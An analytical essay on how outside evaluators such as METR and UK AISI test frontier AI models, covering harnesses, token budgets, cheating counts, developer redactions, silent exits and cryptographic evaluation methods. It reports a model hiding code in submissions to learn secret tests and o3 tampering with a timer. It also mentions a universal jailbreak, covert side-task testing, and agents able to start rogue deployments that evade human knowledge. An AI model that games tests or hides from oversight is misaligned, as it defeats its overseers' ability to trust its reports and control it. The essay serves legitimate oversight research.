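In METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's own harness, Codex, did worse than METR's usual harness. This is surprising because developers know which tools and settings suit their models, so their advice on the harness should be among the most useful information they can share. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with its usual harness. A simple harness that condensed earlier work to save space also seemed to do worse. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR couldn't run all three harnesses on the same set of tasks. METR suspected that Codex was designed for slightly different kinds of work.

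If METR had used only the developer's harness, it would probably have underestimated the model. The opposite can also happen, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.5 on long hacking exercises. The results don't conflict, because the models and tasks were different. An evaluator that wants to find the limit of a model's ability should try both the developer's harness and its own, and report the better result.

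METR doesn't compare its GPT-5.6 Sol results with and without OpenAI's guide to setting up Codex, so the guide's effect is unknown.

The token budget can matter more than the harness. In UK AISI's hacking test, a tenfold increase in tokens brought a gain of up to 59%. By contrast, METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to that point, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

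UK AISI made this choice itself and needed no new information from the developer, but it did need enough free or affordable usage to spend 100 million tokens on a single attempt. A developer that sets a low usage limit can therefore reduce a score without withholding any information.

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to set a low token budget. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate set of shorter hacking tasks on which the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens, so that it can compare new models with old ones. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and always solved the sixth when UK AISI removed it. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. The time horizon measured with the limit is useful for tracking progress, but it is far too low as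 an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Which version the evaluator gets

An evaluator can raise its own budget, but it can only test the versions of a model that it has. UK AISI tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that new versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of what frontier AI can do.

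Small differences between such tests may be due to chance. GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in one of ten attempts according to its system card and in three of ten according to UK AISI's later article, a gap that luck could easily produce with so few attempts.

OpenAI also gave UK AISI and CAISI a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests about hacking. CAISI's experts worked mainly with the launch version and switched to the other when the launch version refused. This kept refusals from hiding what the model could do, although OpenAI's system card doesn't report how much lower the results would have been without the second version.

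If a developer supplies the wrong version, the evaluator may be unable to reach any conclusion. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI to retest had a configuration problem. UK AISI therefore could not verify whether the final safeguards worked, and the public has only OpenAI's account of the improvements.

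### How METR counts cheating

METR's own decision about how to score runs in which the model cheated affected a published METR score more than any of these changes in access did. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it has also published estimates that count them as successes.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 2 h 45 min | about 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
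| GPT-5.4 | about 6 h | about 13 h | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | more than 270 h | at least 24 |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27. Reviewers confirmed that the model had cheated in 14 of the flagged runs, about 4% of all runs checked. Changing how those 14 runs counted cut the estimate by more than a quarter and lowered the top of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

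The ratio is much larger for Sol, which cheated more often. METR reports that Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. Some of the cheating occurred on the long tasks that affect the estimate most. If a model appears to succeed at almost every long task, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the fitted value of *h* can become enormous.

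Each way of counting cheating has a drawback. Counting it as failure gave Sol a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, but this may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how well a model can fool the scoring system. Leaving out the affected runs left METR with no data on several important long tasks. The resulting estimate of 71 hours is almost uninformative because its interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

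METR's usual rule seems the best default for a headline figure, because a cheated run provides no evidence that the model can do the task. Readers still need the other figures, because although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have looked fairly safe by either count, Sol looks like a very different model depending on which count is used.

Disclosure plays some part here, because an evaluator has to find cheating before deciding how to count it. Access to GPT-5's reasoning helped METR detect many cases, but METR also caught o3 tampering with a timer without relying on such access. A developer also can't tell an evaluator which scoring rule is right. METR says its own prompts and instructions may affect how often models cheat, so the number of cases may depend partly on the evaluator.

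METR's choice of tasks also affects its estimates. When it excluded seven faulty tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models hadn't changed, and METR thought slight differences in the new tasks' difficulty were the likely reason.

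These choices can leave an evaluator more dependent on the developer. OpenAI's internal scores for GPT-4.5 supported an estimate METR had already made, but METR had no robust estimate of its own for Sol and had to rely partly on OpenAI's scores. If evaluators can't build tasks that are long enough and difficult enough to cheat on, they will rely more and more on developers' own test results.

### What a fair comparison would need

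None of these cases had two matched teams test the same model, one with the developer's information and one without. METR's tests of GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 differed in the model, the time allowed and the methods, as well as in what OpenAI disclosed. The cases therefore do not show how much an assurance checklist, for example, improves an evaluation.

The studies of open-weight models that Charnock and colleagues cite are better controlled in one respect, because researchers could use the same model to test methods that require different levels of access. But these studies compare technical tools, so they don't show what an evaluator gains from a developer's answers about training or internal incidents.

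*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a framework for working out how much access, data and computing power an auditor needs for a particular purpose. It suggests that more data or computing power may make important audits possible even when a company refuses deeper access. UK AISI's gains from a larger token budget make this plausible for tests of ability, but it is much less plausible for questions about the developer's conduct. For example, METR could not have found out whether OpenAI let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max do security-critical work without supervision, however much computing power it had.

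Researchers could test this directly by training an open-weight model to hide an ability, then giving two teams the same tasks, budget and number of days. One team would also receive the model's reasoning, a description of its training and advice on the harness. They could then see which team found the hidden ability and how long it took.

Giving both teams the same tasks would be important. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so two teams could easily get estimates that differed by a factor of two just because they used different tasks. Much of that uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks, and that part would largely cancel out if both teams used the same ones. The experiment would also need several teams on each side, because one team might be more skilled than another.

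In the meantime, evaluators could get some evidence from their ordinary work by writing down a provisional conclusion before they read the developer's answers, then publishing what they changed. METR did this for one assumption in its forecast. Before OpenAI had told it anything about the subject, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before release. OpenAI later provided confidential information that let METR make what it called a more confident determination. METR couldn't publish the details, but readers know that it didn't pick the original figure to suit OpenAI's answer.

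## Does developer review change what the public learns?

Judging by METR's published reports, developers' reviews have kept from readers some quotations, technical details and occasionally important evidence, but rarely a conclusion. Published reports are a biased sample, though. Readers can't tell from them which reports were never published, and can seldom tell what the evaluator chose to leave out. Most of the evidence again comes from METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

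### METR's terms since the early pilots

METR's early pilots with developers were entirely under NDA, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some people still assumed METR was an auditor. METR replied that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR noted that no other report then on its website, which already included reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and Claude 3.7, had required this approval. OpenAI therefore increased its control over METR's text as it gave METR more information.

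Sato lists three things METR cut from the GPT-5 report: details and wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI on August 1. He says none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. The checklist cuts probably matter most to readers, who can't judge OpenAI's assurances without their exact wording.

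| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR says happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | Approve or refuse the text | Three kinds of detail removed |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact or veto | One minor criticism reworded |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
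| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact, or leave silently partway through | Some supporting detail removed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol report, June 2026 | Approve or refuse the text | Conclusions and tone unchanged |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact | Quotations limited; tone and emphasis edited |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

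The developers' powers have not shrunk steadily. The four-company pilot in May 2026 included no approval right, but one applied again in June for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote in both March and May that it wanted to limit Anthropic's reviews to redactions. Anthropic still held a veto over a review that METR published in October, though it did not use the veto.

### Checking Anthropic's redactions

Readers can't normally judge a redaction, because they can't see what is underneath. In 2025 Anthropic let METR read its pilot report on sabotage risk with and without the redactions, and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) used four criteria:

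- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were relatively small, accurately marked and, on balance, justified. They mostly concerned how Anthropic filters its data, trains its models and runs its internal research.

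Some of the missing information mattered to METR's assessment. It showed how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise it. From the final public version, readers learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms), but not the estimate itself.

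METR's questions also led to a correction. Anthropic had first indicated that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published more about this in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's checklist answers, but it could tell readers that one of them had been too optimistic.

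An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the published one lists 9 and 3. Anthropic had rewritten its report to address many of the original objections, and some of the published ones were new, so the lower totals don't show that Anthropic talked METR out of half its criticisms.

Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five but quibbled with two of the labels. One passage marked as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Another, removed for "public safety reasons", also concerned operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. These complaints are small, but they suggest that METR checked each redaction individually.

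Anthropic could also redact METR's review. It did so once, and METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training.

The same review made public several things that Anthropic had told METR only in private. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that might reward power-seeking, and the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR found the lower ability slightly reassuring but became slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

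METR sometimes dropped a criticism because of private information that readers can't check. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR had objected that Anthropic didn't analyse why. Anthropic privately explained the cause and METR withdrew the objection, but the public still doesn't know the explanation. METR at least marks these cases, and it also lists every issue it removed after Anthropic revised the report.

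### A critical review under a veto

The May 2026 review is better evidence of what Anthropic will tolerate. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. On the most important question, the most reassuring answer employees could give was that the model had a less than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. That answer covers everything from 0% to just under 50%.

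METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also revealed that Anthropic had miscounted when it reported that none of 16 employees thought the model met the threshold. Five of them had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic had followed up with all five, but one never directly answered the question. METR knew this only because Anthropic had told it.

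Anthropic could have vetoed all this but made no redactions, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

METR published two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the first version. The second version's summary contains no criticism of how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the miscount appears in a footnote and an appendix. If METR had published only that version, most readers would probably have missed the mistake.

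Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, from the start, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders who knew about the review could ask what had happened to the review. OpenAI's sample contract, by contrast, makes even its own terms confidential.

In all three reviews, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low, even though it criticised Anthropic's argument. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company would do with a review in which the evaluator called one of its models too dangerous to use.

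### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report covered companies rather than individual models. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product releases. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR on the pilot, says its work included negotiating agreements for the pilot.

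METR first used a questionnaire to collect non-public details from each company about the abilities of its models, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its research was progressing. METR also got access to each company's most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. It ran its own tests and drew on public evidence, including system cards.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report. Finally, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date.

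A company could leave silently at any point before it had approved any non-public information for publication. The private report came before this approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave. METR doesn't say whether any did.

When a company stayed but redacted its own information, METR told readers only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It did not mark where it had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims. METR says no other important information was redacted, which may well be true, but readers still had less evidence to check its conclusions.

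METR also admits that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR lists this among the effects of needing good relationships with the companies, so without that need it would presumably have kept some of these claims, even though many careful authors would cut them.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The public probably lost more from this than from the missing claims. A regulator or a prospective employee would want to know which of the four companies supervised its agents least well, and publishing that would have given that company a strong reason to improve.

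Even so, the main finding was unflattering. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies may have found the conclusion easier to accept because it applied to all four of them together.

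### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR says in its note on independence that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, "or any other changes we considered problematic". OpenAI could have blocked risk conclusions that relied on non-public information, but METR was free to publish any parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

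That freedom limited OpenAI's power, but not over METR's most important conclusions. Once Sol was public, METR could presumably have measured its time horizon again and reported how often it cheated. But METR trusted none of its three estimates of that horizon. It relied partly on benchmark scores and incident reports from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and that OpenAI's monitoring was partially reassuring. Unless that information had become public, OpenAI could have blocked both conclusions and left readers with only the three estimates.

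METR's statement that the review changed nothing important is credible, since the published report describes a model that cheated at a record rate and tried to conceal misbehaviour. But only METR and OpenAI have seen the earlier draft. The statement also rules out only changes "we considered problematic", so the review could have led to changes that METR thought harmless but others might not.

OpenAI's feedback had more effect on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI agreed at the outset to let them publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information.

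METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could quote only 30, because OpenAI limited the number to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, which lets readers tell an agent's own words from METR's interpretation. This is especially useful because METR was sometimes unsure what a passage meant.

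METR also says it edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In its GPT-5 and Sol reports, it had said that OpenAI's review did not affect the tone. The edits may have made the report fairer or softer, and outsiders can't tell which without the earlier draft. METR stands by its substantive claims.

METR was also aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and says this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The concern is reasonable, since a developer can keep investigators out after a serious incident. But if investigators soften their reports to be invited back, the public learns less from each investigation.

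### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

METR's terms may not be typical. The best source on other arrangements is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety and publishes the answers five of them gave to its survey questions about outside testing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that did not respond as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the five that did, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had not commissioned any outside testing before release, so it had no terms to describe.

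OpenAI said its publication arrangements vary. Evaluators who run their own tests on a released model can publish without approval, but results from before the release need approval. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards, though it shows evaluators its summaries first so they can check the facts. Some findings stay internal. OpenAI says this is because some evaluators prefer not to publish in full, and it cites some government tests as examples.

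OpenAI had given the Future of Life Institute almost the same answer in July 2025, but without selecting "Findings remain internal". The later addition could reflect a change in practice or just a fuller answer.

The only option Google DeepMind selected for Gemini 3.1 Pro was that it publishes its own summary of the evaluators' key findings, and it has the final say over these summaries. It did name three of its testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, which is better than leaving them anonymous. Another respondent said evaluators could publish after a company review and possible redactions.

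A developer's control over a summary is harder to see than its control over a full report. When a company redacts a report, it can mark what it removed. With a three-sentence summary of a 40-page report, readers can't tell whether the company left out an appendix or the main finding.

OpenAI and Meta said the deepest access they had given evaluators was to a helpful-only or base model (one without training to refuse harmful requests). Google DeepMind said its deepest access was to a model with its safety filters off. None of the three reported allowing fine-tuning or access to the model's internal workings, and all three gave evaluators a higher usage limit than the public.

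Google DeepMind also disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that the model card summary had not mentioned them. The changes may not have mattered, but readers of the card could not have known that the tested and released versions differed.

OpenAI and one other respondent said that their longest continuous period of access was more than two weeks. OpenAI didn't choose the "more than three weeks" option, so its period was probably shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example.

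Logging evaluators' prompts and the model's replies can affect publication as well as the secrecy of the test. A developer that keeps these transcripts can work out much of what an evaluator has found before it sees a draft, which gives it more time to decide whether to withdraw. Google DeepMind said that it doesn't log or keep prompts or replies, although evaluators share some of them by agreement. OpenAI offers zero data retention on request, but says this is not always technically possible before a release.

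All these answers are self-reported. The four companies that did not respond also received the four lowest overall scores in the index, partly because the institute gives credit for transparency, including for answering the survey. But the respondents are still not a representative sample of the industry, and published evaluations can be unrepresentative too.

### How silent exits distort the record

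Suppose evaluators assess 100 companies and reach an unfavourable conclusion about 20 of them. If half of those 20 leave silently and all the others stay, the public sees 90 reports, of which 10 are unfavourable. The share of unfavourable results then appears to be about 11% instead of 20%, even though every published report is accurate and unedited.

More generally, if a share *p* of assessments is unfavourable and a share *q* of those disappears, the unfavourable share of the published reports is

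*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Very different situations can produce the same published record.

| Unfavourable assessments | Share of those that disappear | Unfavourable share of published reports |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | none | 11% |
| 20% | half | 11% |
| 33% | three-quarters | 11% |

A reader who has only the published reports can't tell these cases apart, even if each report describes its redactions carefully. Publishing the number of assessments that began would help a lot, and the evaluator wouldn't need to name anyone. Suppose the public knew that 100 assessments had started and 90 had finished, 10 of them with unfavourable results. The true share of unfavourable results would then be between 10% (if all ten missing assessments were favourable) and 20% (if all ten were unfavourable).

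This works less well for a small group. If METR announced that five companies had started its pilot and four had finished, people would quickly guess which one had not. METR could instead publish a total for several years of work, or evaluators could pool their figures.

The numbers in this example are invented, and there is no public evidence that anyone left METR's pilot. Companies may also leave for harmless reasons, such as a lack of staff. If 5% of the companies with favourable assessments also left, the published share would be 11.6%, so a few harmless exits would barely change the result.

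### Edits, missing reports and self-censorship

Editing is the easiest to detect of the ways a developer can influence what the public learns. Redaction marks, lists of cuts and earlier versions show some of the edits. For METR's reports, this evidence suggests that developers have mostly removed supporting material and left the conclusions unchanged. The loss can still be serious, as it was in the October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, because readers can't check a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

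Most of this evidence comes from METR. METR has read Anthropic's unredacted reports and commented on the redactions, but apparently nobody does the same for METR's reports. A second evaluator or a regulator could compare the draft sent to the developer with the published text and state whether the conclusions had changed. That reviewer would need permission to see the confidential material but wouldn't have to repeat any tests.

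Missing reports are much harder to detect. In the list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, all 12 marked as partnerships concern OpenAI or Anthropic. METR names Amazon among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments and says that xAI has given it access and tokens, but the list has no evaluation of a model from either company. Likely explanations are that the results went into a company's own documents or that METR used the access for other research. It would also be odd for METR to name Amazon publicly if Amazon had withdrawn from an assessment on condition that METR keep silent about it.

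METR keeps secret which developer's unreleased model it is testing, so it may not be free to correct a wrong guess. Epoch AI was in a similar position when it needed OpenAI's permission to say that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

Developers can sometimes explain why an evaluator published nothing. METR published no evaluation of GPT-5.5, which might have looked suspicious. OpenAI explained in its survey answer that METR had early access to the model but chose not to evaluate it directly, because it had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer-term assessment. Outsiders could look for other gaps by comparing the testers that developers name in system cards and surveys with the reports those testers publish. They would miss any testers that no one names. In the 2025 survey, one developer said it intended to share its model with independent evaluators but preferred not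 to identify them.

Self-censorship may leave no trace, because an evaluator can drop a claim before anyone outside sees it. The best evidence is the evaluator's own admission, and METR has made two, about the four-company pilot and the Hugging Face investigation. Evaluators that depend more on developers have made fewer such admissions, or none that are widely known, but that doesn't make them more independent. In its survey answers, OpenAI listed only METR, UK AISI and CAISI as having no financial ties to it. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only as having no governance ties.

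Comparing METR's partnership reports with its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen, in which no company took part, wouldn't settle the question because the models were different and METR knew far less about how the DeepSeek and Qwen developers worked. A fairer test would give the same confidential evidence to two teams, only one of which hoped to work with the developer again, and compare their reports. The developer would have to agree to this.

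More simply, an evaluator could, on its own, have its staff record each critical claim they drop and why, then publish the record a few years later, as far as its contracts allow. Readers could then see whether the claims were weak or merely awkward for the company. Staff might still omit the most embarrassing cases, but they would have to do so knowingly.

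## Can technical means let both sides keep their secrets?

An evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. Researchers have done this with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and simple question-and-answer tests. Evaluators of the largest models still rely mostly on promises, partly because the stronger methods are hard to apply to a model spread across many chips or to a task that lasts for hours.

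| Arrangement | Whom the two sides must trust | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The developer | Every question, since each one passes through the developer's computers |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The developer with the questions, the visitors with what they see | The questions, and whatever the visitors remember |
| Neutral host | The host | Everything, if the host is careless or dishonest |
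| Secure hardware | The chip's maker, and whoever checked the test program | Whatever the program outputs, or everything if someone breaks the chip's protection |
| Joint computation on encrypted data | Each other, to follow the procedure | The score; both sides also know the model's architecture |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, as far as the calculation goes | The questions, which the developer sees |

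### Promises, visits and neutral hosts

Under zero data retention, the evaluator sends an encrypted question, the developer's server decrypts it so that the model can read it, and the server then discards the question and the reply. This costs little and works with models of any size. But the question is readable while it is on the developer's server, and the evaluator can't check that nobody copied it. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) therefore argues that a test stays private only if someone other than the model's provider runs it.

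Zero data retention is more useful against accidents, because a developer that deletes prompts at once can't later train on them by mistake. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that researchers in 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by using services whose terms allowed training on their prompts. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked items from 263 benchmarks.

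Evaluators can also visit the developer and work on its computers, where they can examine a model's internals without taking a copy away. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called this the preferred format for tests that need deep access but said it was not yet feasible. METR and Redwood Research have since shown that it is feasible for small teams, by visiting OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. However, they had no secret test to protect. Visitors with a held-out test would have to run it on the developer's machines, so a visit protects the developer's weights much better than the evaluator's questions.

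With a neutral host, the developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the test, and the host runs the test on the model and reports the score. This takes no more computing than an ordinary test. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B this way as a baseline and needed about 0.05 seconds per question. It is difficult to find a host that a frontier developer would trust with its weights. A government body is one candidate, and the European Commission's draft rules would let it demand the weights.

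### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one in place of the neutral host:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves it.
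3. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of which software the enclave is running and which public key belongs to it. Both sides check the signature and compare the software with the published version.
4. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the evaluator does the same with its program and questions.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and outputs a single score.
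6. The chip signs a second attestation, which ties the score to hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model, the program and the questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips (GPUs). Schnabl and colleagues say this cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens for the enclave and $0.12 for an ordinary GPU, suggest a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Limited memory also forced them to compress the model, which then scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. An evaluator who tests a compressed version could easily underestimate a model's dangerous abilities.

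Most of that slowdown came from the lack of GPUs. When Rajore and colleagues switched an Nvidia H100 GPU to its confidential mode, Llama 2 7B slowed down by only about 1%. But the largest models need many GPUs at once, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that secure hardware did not yet support this. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the approach doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips designed by Google and Amazon.

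OpenMined, which develops privacy software, described evaluations in enclaves in 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues consider that work hard to generalise or reproduce. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have published a design for servers that must prove they are trustworthy before they can read users' data. This research is about protecting customers and model weights rather than outside evaluation, but a developer that built such servers could probably use them for evaluators too.

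Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on two makers' chips would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but a thief could then get both the model and the test by breaking into either chip's enclave.

Giving the evaluator only a single score is another weakness. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, which METR could find only by examining the runs. An enclave could release full transcripts to the evaluator, but the test program could hide pieces of the weights in thousands of pages of text, which it could hardly do in a single percentage. Someone both sides trust would need to inspect the program first.

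### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each keep their data on their own computer. The two machines run the calculation together by exchanging messages that look random, and reveal only the result.

Rajore and colleagues estimated how much time and data transfer Llama 2 7B would need for a test of 5,153 short questions. Each question took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as with the neutral host, so the whole test would take nearly 18 hours instead of under five minutes. The machines would also exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, or 39 gigabytes per question.

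This is tolerable for short questions but far too slow for long tasks. At the rate measured on 100-token samples, one attempt with the 32 million tokens that METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would take about 45 days, even with this small model. The system also depends on both sides following the procedure faithfully. If a developer entered the weights of a different model, the result would be valid for that model, not the one the evaluator meant to test.

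### Proving a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights it used. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to test scores. The developer publishes *H*(*W*), a hash of its weights *W*, and runs the model on questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to get answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. It then proves this statement:

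*There are weights W with the published hash such that f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ for every i.*

Here *f* is the model's architecture, which outsiders can partly infer from the proof. Another proof can cover the scoring, so the developer publishes only the accuracy and keeps the answers private. Anyone can check the result in seconds.

A zero-knowledge proof protects the model's weights and stops the developer from inventing a score, but it doesn't keep the test secret. The developer has to run the model to make the proof, so it sees every question.

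Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. In 2024 South and colleagues needed 46 minutes for one proof on a language model with 250,000 parameters. *DiFR* (2025) cites a later system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. By November 2026 Anthropic had a system called FlashProve that worked on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100 and that its proofs hide the weights. Song estimates that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to process the same input text.

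Model size alone no longer rules out cryptographic proofs, but FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of 1,024 tokens. That could be enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for an agent that works for hours. Solberg's own system proves whole replies, covering 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models.

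Both systems also prove the behaviour of a copy of the model, not the original. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the server's other work. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the developer converts the model to whole numbers. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Copies of two newer Qwen models scored 1.4 to 1.7 points lower than the originals on two standard benchmarks. This loss is small enough for many purposes, but readers should know that the proven score is for the copy.

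Song proposes checking random samples of the original model's computation instead. With the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would require about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster spot check that takes milliseconds on Llama 2 7B but discloses the weights it checks.

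### Committing to a test in advance

A simpler tool protects the developer against an evaluator that changes its test after seeing the results. Suppose an evaluator will receive a model on March 8. On March 1 it puts its 200 questions, the answers and the scoring rules in a file *T*, chooses a long random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *T*),

where ‖ means that *r* and *T* are joined together and *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The result is a string of 64 characters. Nobody can work out the questions from it, and changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different string. The random number stops a developer that has guessed the contents from confirming its guess by hashing them.

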